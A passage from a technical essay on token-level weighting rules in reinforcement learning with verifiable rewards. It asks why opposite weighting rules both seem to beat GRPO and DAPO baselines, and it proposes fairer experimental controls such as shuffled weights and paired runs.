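The two divergence rules differ by 0.13 points, and both beat DAPO by about 2.5 points. The reported spread is 1.35 points for DAPO, 0.05 for favoring the least changed tokens and 0.79 for favoring the most changed. If these are standard deviations, each rule leads DAPO by about three standard errors, which is only suggestive with three runs per method.

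The experiment doesn't test the positions that mattered in the token swaps, though. The swaps measured change from the base model over a whole training run, while $D$ measures change within one batch. $D$ is exactly zero at the first of the 16 updates on each batch and stays small for most tokens afterwards. Even with $\alpha$ at its final value of 50, a token whose probability has risen by 20% gets a weight of only 1.06. The weighting also started at step 100 for the most changed tokens and step 150 for the least changed, so the two rules aren't exact opposites.

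### Why opposite rules can both help

Differences between tasks and models explain some of the disagreement. On the puzzles, Yang and colleagues found that GRPO did much worse without the gradients of common tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues found no loss in mathematics performance when they trained only on high-entropy tokens. The number of updates per batch also varies, from two in Yang and colleagues' experiments to 16 in Huang and colleagues', and with more updates, clipping removes more of the rare tokens. But these differences don't explain the results in the table above, where the opposite rules in each pair both improved the same model on the same tests.

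A change in effective step size is not a convincing explanation either. In the three-token example, giving rare tokens less weight with $\alpha=0.3$ shortens a typical noisy gradient by 26%, and giving them more weight with $\alpha=0.2$ lengthens it by 17%. But all these experiments used AdamW or a similar optimizer, which largely cancels a steady change in gradient length. If shorter steps were better, longer ones should also have hurt, and they didn't. Lopti makes twice as many optimizer steps as GRPO, but the reversed order did too and failed, so the extra steps alone don't explain Lopti's success.

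Entropy is a better candidate for explaining the two rules about rare tokens. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, entropy was clearly lower when rare tokens had less weight, partly because of the tighter clipping limit, and the model solved fewer problems within 16 attempts. The two rules may have raised accuracy in different ways, one by keeping more alternatives available and the other by concentrating probability on answers that were already good.

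Weights that depend on the sampled token can even move probabilities where the choice of token doesn't matter. Suppose the model is choosing between synonyms, and responses that reach this point beat the baseline by $c$ on average whichever synonym it picks. Without reweighting, the pushes cancel. With it, the average push on synonym A's logit is

$$c\,p_A\,(w_A-\bar w),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight at that position. For synonyms at 0.6 and 0.4, giving rare tokens less weight with $\alpha=0.3$ pushes the likelier synonym by $+0.014c$, and giving them more weight with $\alpha=0.2$ pushes it by $-0.010c$. In promising responses, the first rule therefore makes the model more certain of its usual wording and the second makes it less certain. In unpromising ones, where $c$ is negative, the effects reverse. These pushes are small, but they don't average to zero at such a position as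 ordinary noise does.

A weak baseline can make almost any change look good, and *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually well-documented example. Its rule treats a token as more uncertain when the margin between the two most probable tokens is smaller. An uncertain token gets up to four times the weight of a confident one in responses with a positive advantage, and as little as a quarter in responses with a negative advantage. The rule then rescales the weights to keep each response's average advantage unchanged. In a correct response with one uncertain token and nine confident ones, the uncertain token gets a weight of 3.1 and the others get 0.77. In a wrong response, these weights are 0.27 and 1.08.

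These weights vary far more than those of the other weighting rules, and they gave larger gains on mathematics than any other rule. Averaged over five random selections of training problems, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 36.0% for MiniCPM5-2B-Base, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 9.0 points for the gain. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it rose from 23.0% to 27.8% over three selections. Accuracy improved for every selection.

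However, answers became two to three times longer. The largest gains came from the two MiniCPM selections where plain GRPO had produced very short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens. The weights may have helped mainly by preventing GRPO from shortening the model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues note that they did not test random weights, weights based on entropy or a baseline with answers of the same length, so they can't say whether it matters which tokens receive the credit.

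Single runs can also mislead. In their data, plain GRPO scored between 24.7% and 34.7% depending only on the selection of training problems, and its best run beat three of the five runs with margin weights. Small tests add sampling noise, which has a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points with 32 attempts at each of 30 problems. Tuning also biases comparisons. If scores had a standard deviation of 1.35 points across runs and a team tried three settings of a rule that had no effect, the best would on average beat the baseline's mean by about 1.1 points, which is close to many of the gains reported for mathematics.

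### A fair test

A fair test would compare both signs of the same rule, at strengths large enough to have a noticeable effect. For rare tokens, that means weighting each token by $1+s(1-p)$ with positive and negative values of $s$, and running $s=0$ through the same software as a baseline. Each version should keep the average weight in a response at 1, as Liu and colleagues did, so that the rule doesn't change the balance between right and wrong answers. All versions should also take the same number of optimizer steps, and their parameter changes should be the same size after Adam has rescaled the gradients.

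The most important control would randomly shuffle the weights among the tokens of each response. This would keep the same weights but break their link to particular tokens. Another baseline could adjust GRPO's clipping limits to match the rule's entropy, and a third could match its response length.

Every version should train on the same selections of problems, because comparing runs in pairs removes much of the noise. In Liu and colleagues' MiniCPM experiments, the standard deviation of the difference between methods was 2.4 points when the runs shared training problems, and would have been about 4.7 if they had not. Even with this pairing, researchers would need about ten pairs of runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.5 points, and about 45 pairs for a gain of one point. Researchers should also give the baseline as much tuning as the rule, choose settings on separate problems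 and test on several hundred new problems.

If the favored tokens matter more, giving them more weight should work better than shuffling the weights, and giving them less weight should work worse. If shuffled weights do as well as either, the choice of tokens isn't responsible for the gain. DelTA's comparison of the top, random and bottom halves of its token ranking comes closest to the first pattern, but it used only one training run for each.
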